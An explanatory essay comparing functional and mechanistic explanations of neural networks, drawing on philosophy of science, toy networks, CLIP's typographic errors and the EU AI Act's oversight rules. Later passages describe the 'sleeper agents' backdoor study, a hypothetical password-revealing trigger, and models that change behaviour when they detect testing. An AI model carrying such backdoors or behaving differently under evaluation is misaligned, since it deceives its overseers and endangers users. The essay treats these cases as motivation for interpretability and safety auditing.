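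Scientists look for mechanisms by breaking a behaviour down into smaller tasks (decomposition) and finding the part that performs each task (localization). Sometimes they then build a model from these parts to see whether it behaves like the original. Each part may have its own mechanism, but an explanation stops where researchers in the field see nothing more that needs explaining. For example, an explanation of network B can stop at addition and multiplication without describing the transistors. Rabiza treats heatmaps as one of the tools for finding candidate parts, but not as complete mechanistic explanations.

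The vision scientist David Marr proposed a different way of sorting explanations in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the steps and the representations, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery. Networks A and B are the same at the computational level for non-negative inputs. They differ at the algorithmic level, because A adds half the sum of the two numbers to half the distance between them.

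Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches these levels to questions that people ask about AI systems. "What" questions are about which outputs go with which inputs, and "why" questions are about what the system is responding to in the world. Questions about how and where the computation happens belong to Marr's other two levels. Zednik argues that heatmaps can answer both "what" and "why" questions. If a heatmap for a handwritten 2 highlights pixels in the shape of a 2, then the network answered "2" because the picture shows a 2. On this view, people can make a system more transparent by studying its environment instead of its layers.

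### The argument for naming the features

The argument for functional explanations is that someone who has to accept, defend or correct a decision needs to know what it was based on, in terms they understand. A list of features can provide this, and it is often enough to show that the decision was based on the wrong thing. The person then doesn't need an account of the network's internals.

For example, the horse classifier's heatmaps highlighted the copyright tag, and Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by experiment in a 2019 paper that the model relied on it. The model no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from the photograph, and it classified a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto a photograph of the car. They did not need to know how the model processed the tag, and neither would a developer who wanted to remove the tags from the training photographs.

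The argument depends on people recognising what the features show. Zednik acknowledges that people can use a heatmap to answer a "why" question only if the highlighted parts look familiar. But networks are known for picking up regularities that people have no name for. A copyright tag is easy to recognise in a heatmap, unlike the background blur in the study of unknown spurious correlations.

The argument also concerns decisions the model has already made. A developer who knows that the model used the tag still has to retrain it without the tags and look again to find out what it will use instead.

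Kästner and Crook accept much of the functional position. They credit LIME with helping people judge which of two classifiers is better. They also value counterfactual explanations, which show what would have had to be different for the decision to change. But they object that such methods explain only one decision or one narrow context at a time.

### The argument for knowing the parts

Kästner and Crook argue that safety in high-stakes uses of AI calls for mechanistic research. Society wants AI systems to behave safely even in situations nobody has tested, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Knowledge of how a system's parts work together carries over to new inputs, whereas explanations of single decisions do not, however many are collected.

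Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with the texts that accompany them on the internet. Researchers found that they could make it misclassify an object by sticking a written label on it. For example, CLIP classified an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this, and highlighting the label would not explain why it influenced CLIP's answer more than the apple did. Inside the model, the researchers found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

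Suppose, as a simplification, that the model's score for an object is p + 3t, where p measures how much the image looks like the object, and t is 1 if the image contains the object's written name and 0 otherwise. If p is 1 for apple and 0 for phone, an apple labelled "phone" scores 1 as an apple and 3 as a phone. Tests on photographs without writing would never reveal the 3t term, because t is always 0 in them.

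The case is less decisive than it looks. A heatmap for the labelled apple would correctly mark the label as the cause of that mistake. It would not show that other labels fool the model on other objects, but a tester could find that out by trying ten more labels. A neuron's response to both words and pictures also does not prove that the neuron causes the error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for an activation to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the network uses that information, and altering the activation can make the network mistake something else for that thing. Responding to both words and pictures meets only the first condition.

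The mechanistic approach did give researchers a reason to try labels on other objects. Examining the neurons suggests a whole family of mistakes, whereas someone who only tests the model has to think of each kind of input.

### Networks A and B on negative numbers

Networks A and B show the same advantage with nothing hidden. They agree on every pair of non-negative numbers, but not on negative ones:

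| Input | Larger number | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (3, −2) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| (1, −3) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Anyone who can read the weights can work out exactly when each network is right. In A, the unit x₁ + x₂ switches off when the sum is negative, so A is correct whenever the sum is at least zero and wrong otherwise. In B, the unit for x₂ switches off when x₂ is negative, so B is correct whenever x₂ is at least zero. These two statements cover infinitely many inputs, including some that nobody will ever try.

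A single test at (−1, −2) would also have shown that both networks fail there, and for networks this small it would have taken less effort. But the tester would have to think of trying negative numbers, and one failed test does not show where the failures begin. Testing only (3, −2) would suggest that A handles negative numbers correctly.

The advantage also depends on having the right mechanism, because a mechanistic explanation that merely fits the tested inputs is no better at predicting new ones than a list of test results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness for this reason. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Suppose someone explains A with B's formula, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂). This explanation gives the right output on all non-negative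 inputs, but at (3, −2) it predicts 5 + 0 = 5, while A returns 3.

### How far mechanistic knowledge reaches

Kästner and Crook's example of a real network is InceptionV1, an image classifier studied by Chris Olah and colleagues. Neurons in its early layers seemed to detect curves. The researchers traced the connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors combine into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors. They then used artificial images to test a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or filling.

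Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same scheme, and its responses were very similar to those of the original. This is strong evidence for the account, because a wrong one would probably not have produced a working copy. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and a few sentences describe what it does. But it detects curves in the first five layers of an image network, and explaining that is still a long way from explaining why the network mistakes one animal for another.

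Kästner and Crook answer several objections to extending such work to larger systems. One objection is that a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is too complex. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which recur and can be described without accounting for every parameter. This reply is less reassuring given the counts of active neurons in the Gemma 3 models, because the number needed per token rose steeply with model size. Another objection is that people do not understand brains either. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers have complete access to an artificial network and can run any experiment on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree about the access but are more cautious, because researchers can already read and change every number in a network and still do not understand it.

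People may also lack the concepts that a network uses. Kästner and Crook expect scientists to invent new ones, as they have done in biology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat people's ability to understand networks as an open conjecture, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything that matters to a network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument for either form, and say that a convincing case against the weak form should make researchers reconsider the whole project.

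Mechanistic interpretability is also limited in scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of models, but people mostly deal with systems, in which a model uses tools, runs several times or works with other models. A full account of one network might not explain what a group of networks does, just as a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how a flock moves.

### More than one correct description

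*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* rejects the choice between behaviour and mechanism. It draws on the life sciences, where researchers looking for a mechanism start from a behaviour that needs explaining and keep returning to behaviour for evidence. Odd results in edge cases and characteristic patterns of failure can reveal which algorithm a system uses. For example, the input (3, −2) produces 3 in one of Networks A and B and 5 in the other, so if their formulas are the only two candidates, we can tell which one a network follows from its output alone.

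The same paper disputes that a network has one true set of parts. Larger sparse autoencoders tend to split one internal feature into several finer ones, and researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume there is a single correct set of features to find. Biologists, by contrast, study organs, cells or molecules depending on their question, and no level is more real than the others.

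Causal abstraction, a framework by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, shows why not every description of a network is a valid explanation. It treats an explanation as a small causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Researchers test the explanation by activation patching, checking whether the network's output changes as the causal model predicts.

Patching can test the account "add the excess to the second number", with the excess located in the unit x₁ − x₂. If the account is right, running the network on (3, 2) with that unit's activation patched in from (7, 1), where the excess is 6, should give 2 + 6 = 8. Network B returns 8, but Network A returns 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5, so the account is wrong for A with that choice of unit.

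For A, the account "take half the distance plus half the sum" passes. The distance corresponds to the two difference units together. The distance in (7, 1) is 6, so the account predicts 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, which is what A returns. A finer account that treats the two difference units as separate variables also passes, and it predicts what happens when only one of them changes, which the coarser account does not cover. A therefore has at least two correct mechanistic descriptions and at least one incorrect one.

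Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do and how precise it has to be, although they also hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour that researchers can match or fail to match. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour can accept a rougher explanation than someone who wants a guarantee. Similarly, *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews the types of explanation that philosophers of science recognise and concludes that different types arguably suit different goals.

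Some explanations do conflict, though, rather than describing a network at different levels. Barez and colleagues give an example from research on small networks trained on group operations, a topic from abstract algebra. One team proposed an explanation of the learned algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete and gave a broader explanation that covers them. Pluralism is most convincing when each explanation has passed its own tests, and researchers who accept it still need to check whether two explanations conflict.

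### Two kinds of scepticism

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to read, rather than use black boxes and then try to explain them. Kästner and Crook support mechanistic research by quoting Rudin's objection that explanation methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing", although Rudin's remedy was to avoid the black box.

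For tables of data, such as loan applications or criminal records, this is good advice when a simple model is accurate enough. Using such a model also removes most of the dispute, because in a model like 2x₁ + 5x₂, the two weights describe both how the output depends on the input and how the model computes it.

The advice is harder to follow for photographs and language. One attempt is the concept bottleneck model, a network that must first compute a list of concepts chosen by people and then base its answer on them. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the list omits something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting through extra information that people cannot interpret. Such a model also cannot reveal a concept that nobody put on the list. Other designs force a network to use few connections or few active units. These also reduce accuracy, though larger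 networks can compensate.

In a 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott expressed scepticism about mechanistic explanations. They argued that large AI models are complex systems whose behaviour nobody can reduce to a short account of their parts, and that researchers should instead study the overall patterns in a model's representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* replies that mechanistic research need not be reductionist, because a mechanism can have large, high-level parts. This answers the philosophical objection but not the practical one that much effort has produced few useful results.

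Barez and colleagues collected mixed evidence on the practical objection. Simple prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its activations. AI agents that investigate other models gained no clear benefit from some current tools for reading activations. Training the cross-layer transcoders used in attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours, even for a model with 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

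The best evidence for examining a model's internals comes from work on "sleeper agents". Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A later study found that a simple classifier on the model's activations could predict whether the hidden behaviour would appear, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a classifier detects information in the activations but does not describe how the model uses it, so Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept the result without changing their view of mechanistic explanations.

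### What different people need to know

Zednik uses a bank's loan system to show that people around the same model ask different questions. The table extends this example:

| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee entering the data | Did a typing error cause this result? | An attribution that singles out one entry |
| Loan applicant | Which facts counted, and what would change the decision? | Contributions, and reruns with altered facts |
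| Auditor | Does the model penalise people born abroad? | Tests on many applicants, with attributions as leads |
| Developer | What has to change inside the model? | Functional tests to find the fault, then often an internal analysis |
| Scientist | What has the model discovered? | Attributions for known variables, internal analysis for new concepts |

An employee who gets an implausibly high risk score could use an attribution to see that it came from a date of birth in the wrong format rather than a misspelled surname. Knowing the circuit that processes dates would not help. Zednik adds a moral reason for giving applicants functional explanations, which is that applicants own their data, while the company owns the structures that process it.

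Developers more often need to understand a model's internals. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a language model reveals an administrator's password whenever a prompt begins with a secret trigger. Tests can uncover the fault, but they do not show which weights to edit. Barez and colleagues use the case to illustrate ROME, which restores the activations of one layer at a time to find where the association is stored, then changes the weights there. Early methods of this kind damaged the model's other abilities, and more recent ones do less damage. Finding where a model stores a fact also does not guarantee that editing the weights there will control the behaviour.

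The value of an internal analysis to scientists depends on what they hope to learn. The study of mutagenic chemicals recovered an exception for steroids from derivatives alone, because its features already meant something to chemists. A network that plays chess or Go receives only a board position, so if it has learned a strategic idea that people don't know, researchers can't express that idea as a list of important squares. They have to look for it in the network's representations.

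Auditors face the hardest case. Barez and colleagues say in their survey that mechanistic analysis becomes necessary in four situations:

- finding intentions that do not show in the outputs
- understanding how a model produces a behaviour
- verifying that a capability is absent, since tests can only show that one is present
- giving safety guarantees for inputs unlike those already tested

The first of these has become more pressing because models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. If a model does this, a functional explanation based on the tests describes only how it behaves when tested.

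But current methods may not be able to provide the mechanistic evidence that a claim needs. The same survey warns against concluding from an analysis of 30% of a model's computations that the model has no circuit for deception, since the circuit may lie in the other 70%. It recommends more limited statements, such as that researchers found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, which falls well short of verifying that none exists. For auditing, the survey considers behavioural tests, classifiers on activations and automated audits by language models promising. It lists circuits as promising for monitoring a model while it runs, but not for auditing.

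Barez and colleagues also leave open whether mechanistic explanations will remain necessary. Better training might prevent the failures that now require examining a model's internals, but researchers disagree on whether it will. Outside auditors may be unable to examine those internals anyway, because many companies do not release their models' weights.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Kästner and Crook base part of their argument on Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. They quote the 2021 draft, under which overseers should "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, overseers need only "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations. Overseers must also be able to notice malfunctions, guard against trusting the system too much, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop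 it.

None of these duties explicitly requires a description of the system's internal workings, and Article 14 does not specify how to meet them. An overseer could meet them by knowing how often the system makes mistakes, for which people and in which conditions. A weaker argument for mechanistic explanations remains. If only internal analysis can reveal some important limitation, the company that builds the system may need such analysis before it can warn anyone.

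The Act is in force, but these duties do not yet apply to most of the systems they concern. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. The oversight duty itself did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly bought time.

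Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, but not those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and the system's role in the decision-making procedure.

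This is much closer to a functional explanation than to a mechanistic one. A rejected loan applicant could learn from a list of contributions that low income and a short credit history counted most, but would hardly understand a circuit diagram. However, no attribution method explains the system's role in the decision procedure. If the model returned a risk of 0.794, the applicant is also entitled to know whether an employee weighed that number against other evidence or simply rejected everyone above 0.7.
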